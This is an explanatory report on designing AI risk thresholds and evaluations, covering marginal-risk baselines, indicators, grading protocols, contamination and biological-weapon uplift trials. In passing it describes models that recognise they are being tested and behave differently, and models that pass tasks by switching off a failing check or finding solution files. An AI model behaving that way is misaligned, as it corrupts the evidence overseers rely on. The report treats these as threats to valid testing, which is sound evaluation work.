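The idea of hard limits, or red lines, comes partly from arms control and humanitarian law, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), and supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want clear, verifiable limits that apply to everyone. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether such lines would work. Some doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and one feared that lines drawn too early would hold back useful work. Another noted that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract danger behind it. A score on a set of engineering tasks, for example, is easier to measure than "autonomous self-improvement"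 but may miss the danger that phrase describes. A former employee of an AI company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is a fair argument for having a few of them, for outcomes so bad that a company shouldn't weigh them against possible benefits.

### Risk compared with what?

The regulator in the worked example tolerated an *increase* in risk, which has to be measured from a baseline. This increase is called marginal risk, while absolute risk is the total. Marginal risk is easier to estimate because an uplift study can measure the model's effect even if nobody knows how many attackers exist. Developers disagree about whether the baseline should be today's world, including every AI model already available, or the world at a fixed past date, such as 2023.

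One good reason to use today's world as the baseline is that it shows what releasing a model would change. If criminals can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict safeguards on the next one may protect nobody. The Frontier Model Forum adds that dangers also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others proceed with weaker protections.

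Measuring a new model's added risk against today's world leaves out the increases caused by earlier models. Suppose each new model in the invented example raises the attackers' multiplier by 0.5 over the model before it. Each adds exactly the tolerated 1 in 10,000 a year compared with its predecessor, so each passes. After ten releases, the multiplier is 6 and the yearly risk has grown from 2 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000, although no company has broken its rule. Against a fixed baseline, the first model would pass at 1.5, but the second would fail at 2 unless it had safeguards. The Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep", and Ziosi and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic.

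Measuring against today's world also makes a new model look safer when existing models are more dangerous. For example, a new model might have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once, when two rival models already exist. If each rival also has an independent 10% chance, the new model raises the total risk from 19% to 27.1%, an increase of 8.1 percentage points. If each rival has a 50% chance, the new model raises the total from 75% to 77.5%, an increase of only 2.5 points, even though it is just as dangerous as before. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes the broader complaint that the concept has come to justify unacceptable risks. This is a sound objection to using marginal risk as the only limit, but it goes too far as an objection to every use of the concept.

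Some companies' rules also take competitors into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 referred to marginal risk relative to other developers' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer had released a highly capable model without comparable ones, but only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic measured a model without safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider the required safeguards if a competitor went without them.

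To use such a clause, a company has to know how capable the competitor's model is, how good its safeguards are, and how much relaxing its own safeguards would add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of these reliably, because developers keep some safeguards secret and public test results often aren't comparable. Even if a company knew all this, relaxing its safeguards could still raise the total risk. Bad health advice, for example, does more damage as more people receive it, so a second careless chatbot would add to the harm. Two models with different strengths can also be more dangerous together than either is alone, and a single careless release could lead several companies to lower their safeguards at once. Williams and colleagues compare using the clause to an airline asking to cut its safety measures because a rival has had more deaths,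 a request regulators would be unlikely to accept.

Disagreement about baselines also makes published results hard to compare. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently say whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline. If a developer doesn't say, readers can't tell whether "no significant uplift" means no more help than a search engine gave in 2023 or no more than the best chatbot gave last month.

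A designer should set the tolerance against a fixed date and report the increase over today's tools next to it. The increase over today's tools is useful for deciding whether a particular safeguard would achieve anything, but the designer shouldn't use it to judge whether the total risk is acceptable. If the fixed date becomes unworkable, the company can change it publicly and state how much risk the change would allow. Even with a fixed date, if five companies each use the full tolerance and their models help different attackers, the total increase is five times what the regulator intended. *CENTRY* proposes a risk budget that caps the contribution of each component of an AI system. Dividing a budget among competing companies would probably require a regulator.

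### What makes a good indicator

An indicator can trigger protections in time only if it changes before the harm occurs. The number of successful attacks on hospitals is a good measure of damage, but it makes a poor trigger because it rises only after patients have been harmed. A model's success rate at the step where most attacks fail can rise months earlier. Incident counts are still worth collecting because they can show that the risk model was wrong.

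It also needs a defined test. Ziosi and colleagues report that small differences in prompting can change evaluation results considerably, so "performance on hacking tasks" could refer to several numbers. The definition should fix the tasks, tools, number of attempts and scoring. KCIs need a defined test too. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of harmful *requests*, and an attacker rephrases each blocked request up to ten times. If each try has an independent 20% chance of getting through, the filter stops all ten only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. In the worked example, the safeguards denied help to 80% of *attempts* and raised the limit to 3.5. With this filter, the limit would be about 1.56, hardly better than with no safeguards.

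An indicator must have room to rise. If the best models already score 97% on a test, the next one can't score much higher, even if it is much more dangerous. A designer can add harder tasks or use a measure without a natural ceiling, such as how long an expert would take to do the tasks a model can complete. When a model reaches the top of a test, the evaluator should report its ability as "at least" that level and find another test.

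Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. A company could train a model on questions like those in the test, and keeping some tasks secret helps prevent this. It could also test the model with poor tools and report a low score, which is less likely with outside testers. Or it could split a product into parts that each stay under the threshold, so the definition should cover the whole system people will use.

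Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, shows how these qualities can conflict. Developers can measure and forecast it early, and the European AI Act uses it to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. But it does not measure what a model has learned, or the gains from better tools and more computing time after training. It is too crude for a release decision, but it can still help developers decide which models deserve closer study. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as this kind of first filter.

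### Leaving a safety margin

A safety margin is the gap between the limit a company must not exceed and the test result at which it acts. It is needed partly because evaluators may elicit less capability from a model than later users will, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Evaluators can roughly estimate this shortfall by repeating a test with much more effort. If the score keeps rising with effort, the model's true ability is probably higher than measured, and the margin should be wide. As with limits on lead in drinking water, measurement uncertainty should not be used to allow results above the limit.

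A company also needs time to act. For the eight-hour hacking threshold, suppose that the length of challenge its models can solve doubles every four months (another invented figure), that it tests every two months, and that it needs four months to install protections. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the action point in one test, the company acts after the next test two months later, and the protections start working four months after that. Over those six months, the length of challenge its models can solve grows 2.8 times. The company therefore has to set the action point at just under three hours to have protections working by the time its models reach eight.

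Wider margins can trigger protections too early, blocking legitimate users such as a biologist studying a vaccine, and staff who see repeated false alarms may stop taking them seriously. Caution can also compound unnoticed. If an analyst multiplies four inputs and makes each three times worse than the best estimate, the result is 81 times worse, though nobody chose a margin that large. It is better to use best estimates and ranges for the inputs, add the margin once at the end, and record it separately from the limit. Then, if better tests arrive, the company can narrow the margin without appearing to accept more harm.

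## Choosing test methods and writing the protocol

A key risk indicator for the hospital extortion scenario is how often an attacker using the model gets from the first infected machine to the backups. Evaluators could estimate this by asking the model written questions about networks, by running it as an agent in a simulated hospital network, or by giving it to amateurs and recording how far they get. The estimates would probably differ, because each method measures something slightly different and has its own typical error.

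### What each method can show

The costs in this table are rough judgements, and a complicated agent environment can cost more than a small trial.

| Method | What it can show | Cost | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Whether the model has knowledge that a task requires | Low once the questions exist | Evaluators mistake knowledge for the ability to act |
| Automated agent tasks | Whether the model can complete a task with tools | Moderate; engineers must build and secure the environment | Poor tools lower the score; shortcuts raise it |
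| Expert probing | Harms and weaknesses that nobody had listed | Moderate to high; specialists are scarce | Results depend on who looks, and finding nothing proves little |
| Trials with human participants | Whether people do better with the model | High; months of work and often hundreds of people | Too few participants, or participants unlike real attackers |
| Simulated situations that give the model a choice | What the model tends to do when it could misbehave | Moderate | The model may recognise the test, or react to its wording |
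| Monitoring of real use | What users and models do in practice | Continuous; requires access to private data | It starts after release, and hidden misuse goes uncounted |

Evaluators can overstate a result by describing a simple test as if it were a more demanding one. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, worked with the US government on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company's research lead wanted to study, among other things, how much a model could help a novice. Scale found that models generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Those scores measure only the models' own answers, so finding out what novices can do with the models would require an uplift study, which tests people using them.

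Uplift studies are slow, however, and a small one can easily miss a real effect. Official guidance is also recent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for super intelligence) for public comment in November 2026.

For risks that come from the model's own inclinations, simulated choices and monitoring provide the most direct evidence.

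### Cheap tests to screen, costly tests to settle

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises advice published by INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. Evaluators should first ask what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. Even an interesting test is a poor use of a small budget if its result could not change anyone's decision. They should then run light tests to see whether there is anything to investigate further, and state the limitations in their report.

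A light test makes a good screen when the harm depends on the ability it measures. A model that gets almost every question about hospital networks wrong is unlikely to guide an attacker through one, so a very low score on well-chosen questions can justify stopping there. A model with a high score might still fail at the actual work, so the evaluator then runs an agent test or a trial.

However, screening adds its own errors. Suppose the question set catches 90% of dangerous models, the later trial also catches 90%, and their errors are independent. Only models that the question set flags go on to the trial, so the two together catch 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Even a perfect trial would raise that only to 90%. The designer should therefore set the screen's cut-off low and accept some false alarms, since the trial can correct a false alarm but not a miss.

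A screen also stops saving money once nearly every new model fails it. The designer should then find a harder screen or budget to run the costly test on every new model.

### When a result counts

European rules for lead in water specify how an inspector takes the sample and how precise the laboratory must be. The comparable rules for AI tests are less exact. The EU Code requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed the guide in July 2026.

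A test has internal validity if its result comes from what the evaluator meant to vary or measure, not from a fault in the test. For example, if an agent solves a hacking challenge because an engineer left the solution in a folder, its score doesn't measure hacking skill.

A result has external validity if it also holds outside the test. A simulated network with no security staff may be much easier to move through than a hospital's network. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

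A result is reproducible if another team can follow the written protocol and get the same result within the stated uncertainty. Evaluators can make a model's answers vary less by lowering its "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, but the Network notes that some variation remains even at zero, for instance because of how a provider's computers batch requests.

A test also needs construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. A DualChem score could be free of faults, generalize to real chemistry questions and be easy to reproduce, yet still be a poor measure of uplift.

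Improving one kind of validity can weaken another. Cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up the answers, but real attackers have the internet. If the budget allows, the evaluator can run the test with and without internet access, then read the transcripts of the connected runs to see whether the model searched for the answers or for ordinary technical information.

### Two guides and their limits

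The Network based its guide partly on NIST's AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST released it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In late November 2026, NIST's list of updates still showed no final version. The centre that wrote the draft, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

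The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a preliminary consensus in February 2026. Their July guide is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. It leaves out safeguard tests, propensity evaluations, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. It also refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents, although many of its practices apply to agents too. A company designing its own framework will therefore find thorough guidance on automated tests, the cheapest method, but very little on most other methods.

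It also doesn't explain how to build a new test. A separate NIST draft, AI 200-2, offers organisations a four-stage method for developing their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### Purpose, construct and tasks

This example protocol is for an invented screening test based on the hospital scenario. The evaluator gives the model a written description of a hospital's network, with one infected office computer, and asks for a plan to reach the backup servers. A second AI model grades the plan.

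The protocol opens with the purpose, which here is to decide whether to pay for an agent test in a simulated network. It should also state the result that would trigger that test. The Network considers it best practice to preregister, which means agreeing on the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before work on the model begins.

The protocol should then define the construct, which is the ability that the test is supposed to measure. "The ability to plan a workable route to the backups from a written description of the network" is specific enough, whereas "hacking skill" is too vague. The protocol should also list what the construct excludes, such as writing malicious software or avoiding detection by security staff. If the ability has parts, the evaluator should measure them separately, because the next version of a model might improve on one and not another. In this example, a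 model might fail because it doesn't know how backup systems work, or because it knows but can't plan around an obstacle.

The evaluator then looks for tasks. The Network recommends surveying public benchmarks, recording what each one is supposed to measure and, where possible, reading the questions by hand. The tasks should vary in content, so that one quirk doesn't affect them all, and in difficulty, so that the score can rise or fall. Human results on the same tasks make the score easier to interpret. If professional security testers produce workable plans for only 15% of the descriptions, a model that does so for 10% is close to their level.

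Automated grading may also lead evaluators to choose multiple-choice questions, which a computer can easily check, even when the risk lies in long, messy work. The Network therefore wants evaluators to decide deliberately, as part of the design, whether to automate grading. A multiple-choice version of the hospital test would be cheaper, but choosing the best of four routes is much easier than finding one.

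### Eliciting a ceiling or sampling a habit

Evaluators may need very different settings for the same model depending on whether they want to measure the most it can do or what it usually does.

| Setting | The most the model can do | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Tuned for each model | Close to what real users write |
| Tools | The best a determined user could obtain | Those in the product |
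| Reasoning effort | The highest setting, or several settings | The product's default |
| Safeguards | Off, or bypassed | On |
| Attempts | Several, and one success is enough | Every attempt counts |

The rule for combining repeated attempts into a score can alone change the conclusion. Suppose a model produces a workable plan on 20% of its attempts, so its average score is 20%. If the evaluator allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works, the score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If more than half of the ten attempts must work, it is below 1%. The 89% matters when an attacker can try ten plans and see which one works. For a hospital using the model to design its defences, the average or the worst case matters more.

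The Network says that evaluators should always score models with the same criteria and graders, but need not give them the same prompts. To learn how models respond to a given message, evaluators have to send every model that message. To find the most each model can do, they should let the prompts differ, because a prompt that confuses a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better prompt. In that case it seems fairer to put equal effort into each model, such as the same number of engineering days.

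NIST's draft also limits resources so that no system wins a comparison simply by using more computing power. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens (short pieces of text) for an agent's input and output. But an attacker has no such limit, so a test of maximum ability should use several budgets.

A score that is still rising at the largest budget is one of the clearest signs of weak elicitation. Another is that the model fails for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as refusing, misreading the instructions or writing its plan in a format the grader can't read. These are problems with the test, and the evaluator should fix them before concluding anything about the model.

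Tuning prompts can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 22 tasks, and an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on them. Through luck alone, the best of the 20 scores will be about 70% on average, although the true rate is 50% for every prompt.

To prevent this, the Network advises dividing the tasks into separate sets. As a starting point, it suggests two to five tasks for exploring, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final test, which evaluators should not look at while tuning. With 120 network descriptions, that could mean 4 for exploring, 86 for tuning and 30 for the final test.

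If the model solves half of 30 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. A safety evaluator with few tasks should usually put more of them in the final set and accept less tuning, or write new tasks. A larger final set does not make up for poor elicitation, though, so the protocol should also record which settings the evaluator tried and rejected.

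### Scoring, and checking the grader against people

When a program can check the answer, such as whether an agent retrieved a hidden file, the evaluator should normally use one. A written plan has no single correct form, so the hospital test needs a judge and a rubric that lists explicit criteria for each score. Experts are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use another language model as the judge.

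The Network calls for checking such a judge against human judgements on a representative sample. The rate of agreement between the judge and the experts can be misleading, especially when success is rare. Suppose the model writes 1,000 plans, of which 20 are workable, and the judge passes 95% of the workable plans and 5% of the rest. It passes 19 workable plans and 49 unworkable ones, giving a measured success rate of 6.8% when the true rate is 2%. Yet it agrees with the experts on 95% of the plans, and a judge that failed every plan would agree with them on 98%.

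If the evaluator knows both error rates, the correction is simple:

(0.068 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02

Estimating the judge's error rates is harder, because a random sample of 100 plans would contain only about two workable ones, too few to show how often the judge misses a good plan. The evaluator can have the experts grade all 68 plans that the judge passed and a random sample of those it failed, then weight the results to represent the full set. Prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques the Network suggests, also uses a small set of human grades to correct an estimate from a much larger set of machine grades.

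At least two experts should grade some of the same plans without seeing each other's marks. If they often disagree, the rubric is probably unclear, which may also explain why the judge disagrees with them.

A judge is biased if its errors lean in one direction. For example, it may pass long, confident plans that experts reject, or favour answers from models related to it. The evaluator can test whether length or tone affects the grade by changing only that feature of a plan and having the judge grade it again. Adding a second judge helps if the two make different mistakes, but two judges built on the same model may share a bias and confirm each other's errors.

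### Logs and debugging

Evaluators should begin with a small run, so that a bug wastes a few minutes of testing rather than potentially a week. The Network recommends alternating small debugging runs with larger ones until the test works as intended.

Evaluators should keep full logs, because a summary score isn't enough to find most faults. The logs should include everything the model received and produced, its interactions with the test environment, and the judge's inputs and decisions. Evaluators should also record the exact versions of the model, test code and settings, and which company ran the model. They should label each run as debugging, tuning or final, so that later readers don't mistake a failed experiment for a finding.

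The same model can be more or less capable depending on which provider runs it. One provider might store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, or allow only shorter inputs. To catch a degraded copy, evaluators can compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap.

Someone then has to read the transcripts, especially those of failed or surprising runs. Models sometimes score well without doing the task, by searching for the answers online, switching off a check that would have failed, or finding a solution file. They also sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to ability. Sorting the failures into categories, such as refusals, formatting errors and genuine attempts, shows whether one fault explains many of them.

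When there are thousands of transcripts, an AI scanner can search them for signs of cheating or refusal, but its results need to be checked against human judgments, like those of any other AI grader. The Network also wants evaluators to report when a model mentions that it may be in a test, but warns that a model can be aware of this without mentioning it.

If debugging changes the test, the evaluator should give it a new version number and repeat the affected runs. Otherwise the score mixes results from two different tests.

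### What thirty failures in a row can prove

Suppose the model produces no workable plan for any of the 30 descriptions in the final set. The evaluator can't conclude that its success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest rate that would still produce such a run of failures at least 5% of the time is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

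The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 10%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the acceptance standard requires a success rate below 1%, 30 runs can't show that a model meets it, even if none succeeds. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 299 runs if none succeeds, or 473 if one does. The designer should do this calculation before paying for the test. The evaluator should choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the upper bound on the success rate too low.

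Even a success rate below 10% may not be reassuring. At 9.5% per attempt, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. A failed attempt that alerts the hospital may end the attack, but an attacker who can test a plan privately loses almost nothing by failing.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the evaluator uses 10 descriptions and runs each three times. If the model always succeeds or always fails on a given description, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 26%, the same as for 10 runs. Repeating a task measures how reliably the model does that task, so the evaluator has to add new tasks to see how widely the model's ability extends.

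NIST's guidance AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It demonstrates its statistical methods on 22 leading models and three common benchmarks. For safety, the wider population usually matters, because attackers won't face exactly the networks in the test. The 9.5% bound applies to that population only if the 30 descriptions are a fair sample of it.

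Faults in the test weaken the result further. If 12 of the 30 failures turn out to be refusals, only 18 runs tested the model's ability, and the upper bound on its success rate rises to about 15%. Extra runs can't correct for weak elicitation, because even 300 failures with a bad prompt only show that the prompt doesn't work.

### Leaked questions, wrong answers and full marks

When a model's training data contains the questions in a test, the score may reflect memory instead of ability. The usual sign is that the model does much better on the published questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. Evaluators can also plant a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, in the test files. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on them. NIST's draft recommends this technique, according to DCOD. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have trained on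 the questions, since someone may have copied them to another website without it.

Leaked test questions can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the test. In a test of dangerous ability, they raise the score and may cause a false alarm. In a safeguard test, where a high score means that the model refused harmful requests, they can make an unsafe model look safe, which is a more serious error.

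Keeping the questions secret helps prevent models from seeing them before the test. Scale says it withheld DualChem's data for this reason. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 to test models on unpublished data in a closed environment. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the programme's first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. An evaluator who instead sends secret questions through a developer's ordinary service should get a written promise that the developer won't keep them or train on them.

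Outsiders can't check the answer key of a secret test, and keys often need checking. A key is probably wrong when several strong models independently give the same "wrong" answer and experts agree with them. Evaluators should look for such questions first, then check a random sample of the rest. The sample should include questions the models got right, because correcting only the answers that count against the models can only raise their scores.

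Errors in an answer key can also hide saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the strongest models. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. Several models scoring around 90% may therefore seem to have room to improve even though the test is saturated. Experts can check for this by examining the answers marked wrong. If most of these failures are errors in the key, the test is saturated.

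## Testing for help with biological and chemical weapons

When a person carries out the attack and the model only gives advice, the indicator is uplift, the difference the model makes to what people achieve. A model can answer many virology questions correctly and still be of little use to someone who can't keep cells alive in a dish.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure uplift by dividing the performance of people with the model by that of people with only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. They also recommend testing the model alone on the task, which shows whether people add anything to its output or just pass it on.

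The ratio is easy to understand but easy to misread. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, it becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign that the model enables people to do something they could not do before. In a small trial, this may be due to chance. If 6.6% of novices can do a task unaided, a comparison group of ten has about a 51% chance of containing no successes (0.934¹⁰). The ratio can also mislead when it compares marks instead of success rates, because a plan marked 60% is no more likely to work than one marked 30% if both contain a fatal mistake. Evaluators should publish the underlying rates next to the ratio.

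### Novices and experts

The same model can help a novice and a specialist in different ways. A novice doesn't know what to do, what to ask, or when an answer is wrong. A specialist already knows most of this and might use the model to save time or to fill gaps in their knowledge of a neighbouring field.

In a hypothetical example, a model raises a novice's chance of completing a practice task from 1% to 4%, and a specialist's from 40% to 60%. The novice's chance quadruples while the specialist's grows by only half, but the specialist gains 20 percentage points and the novice gains 3. Which gain matters more depends on how many novices and specialists might attempt an attack. A framework therefore needs separate trials and thresholds for each group.

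Expert trials are much harder to run than novice trials. A researcher who helped run the largest novice trial, writing for METR (2026), points out that experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the trials need stricter oversight because their results could help an attacker. Public trials of experts have so far tested planning and prediction on paper rather than laboratory work.

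### Harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones

Evaluators cannot ethically ask participants to make a weapon, so they use stand-in tasks that require similar skills and produce something harmless. They should choose the task based on the threat scenario, so that it includes the kind of laboratory work at which most attempts would fail.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether a stand-in task is suitable. Analysts would rate each task on features such as the expertise and tools it requires and how easily others could detect the work, then calculate how similar any two tasks are. By measuring uplift on many pairs of tasks, they could learn how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other.

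This would be better than choosing stand-ins by intuition, but nobody can run the most dangerous tasks to complete the check, so the final step is always an extrapolation. Their validation protocol also recommends a low minimum correlation of 0.25, at which uplift on the stand-in accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other task. Elsewhere they suggest requiring it to account for more than 25%, which seems a better minimum.

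### From exam questions to experiments

Evaluators usually start with written questions and move towards real work. Each kind of test has its own blind spot.

| Test | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Suggests that the model lacks facts the work requires, if elicitation was good | Shows that the model has the facts, not that a person could use them |
| Troubleshooting and planning | Suggests that the model can't guide someone past likely failures | Shows good advice on paper, which one serious error can make useless |
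| Expert probing | Shows only that these experts found nothing | Shows that the model can give worrying help, not how much it adds to other sources |
| Trials with participants | Suggests little uplift for these people with these models, if the trial was large enough | Shows uplift on the stand-in task, not on a weapon |

Evaluators could use knowledge questions to rule out dangerous capabilities until 2025, when models overtook specialists on most of these tests. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 exceeds the human baseline on all four parts of LAB-Bench that the company uses, which cover reading figures, understanding protocols and working with DNA sequences. Anthropic now reports its models' scores on a separate virology test only to show the trend.

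That virology test covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, which is closer to the help an attacker would need over months of failures. About three dozen experts averaged 22% on it, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices using models scored 28%, partly because their models were older, but also because they didn't use those models as well as they could have.

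The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat specialists on three of the four sets that had specialists' scores, though the comparison is not quite fair because the specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The uplift over other novices was large even though models working alone often did better than the novices who used them.

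Planning tasks test more than the ability to answer separate questions. In a trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Participants using the model with its safeguards removed averaged 63%, while those with only the internet averaged 25%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections was 2.8. The groups had only 8 to 10 people each, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), and Anthropic gives the 63% a margin of 13 points either way. That puts the uplift between 2.0 and 3.0, before allowing for any error in the comparison group's score, so the trial could not show which side of the threshold the model was on. All the participants also made critical mistakes, and none produced a plan that would have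 worked.

Expert probing can reveal help that a fixed set of questions would miss. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot suggested steps he had not asked about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Probing can't settle that dispute because it has no comparison group. An expert can judge whether an answer is accurate and alarming, but not whether a determined person would have found the same material in a library. But the expert can identify the kind of help that a trial should measure next.

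### The largest laboratory trial

Until 2026, most trials were too small or too poorly documented to support firm conclusions. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier public evaluations of harmful tasks. Four give no sample size, and only one released its data. Nearly all the biological evaluations tested planning or answering questions instead of laboratory work.

The largest public laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone received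 four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in.

The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers registered in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three core tasks.

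Four people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this falls just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, they found that for 21 of them, more people had completed the step in the model group than in the internet group.

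Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that access to a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a slight decrease in the chance of success, no effect, or somewhat more than a doubling.

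The trial was too small for its main question, though nobody had reason to expect that. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect such a difference. The true rates were far lower. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, with 80% power and a two-sided test at 5% significance, takes:

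*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.099 × 0.901) + 0.84 × √(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868)]² ÷ 0.066² ≈ 320 per group

Here 0.099 is the average of the two rates and 0.066 is the difference between them. The researchers' one-sided test would need about 250 per group. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is slightly less than a doubling of the rate.

How reassuring such a trial is depends on the limit a company set beforehand. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, and want at least a 95% chance of detecting it. From a base of 6.6%, that takes only about 55 people per group, so this trial was large enough. The upper end of the pooled estimate, 2.62, is also well below five, but it is far above 1.5, the limit without safeguards in the invented example of 20 groups of attackers. A company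 with that limit could not use the trial to show that a model is safe enough, and reporting the result as "no uplift" would be wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues instead recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers call a model safe enough only if the data rule out effects larger than a limit fixed in advance.

Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is one way to relate such results to harm, though it relies on their judgement.

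### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from doing laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it let them watch someone work. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better models may not change the result much.

Difficulty with handling materials may explain less of novices' failure in the lab than it first seemed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Under the original coding, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials and 12 had finished the task, which suggested that the rest had failed at handling. But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. Only 29 used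 suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Choosing the materials was a computational problem, the kind of work a model should be able to help with, but the models had often given incorrect advice.

The 41% is probably too high an estimate for everyone, since the people who chose correctly may also have been the most careful at the bench. It still weakens the case that poor lab technique explains most of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift.

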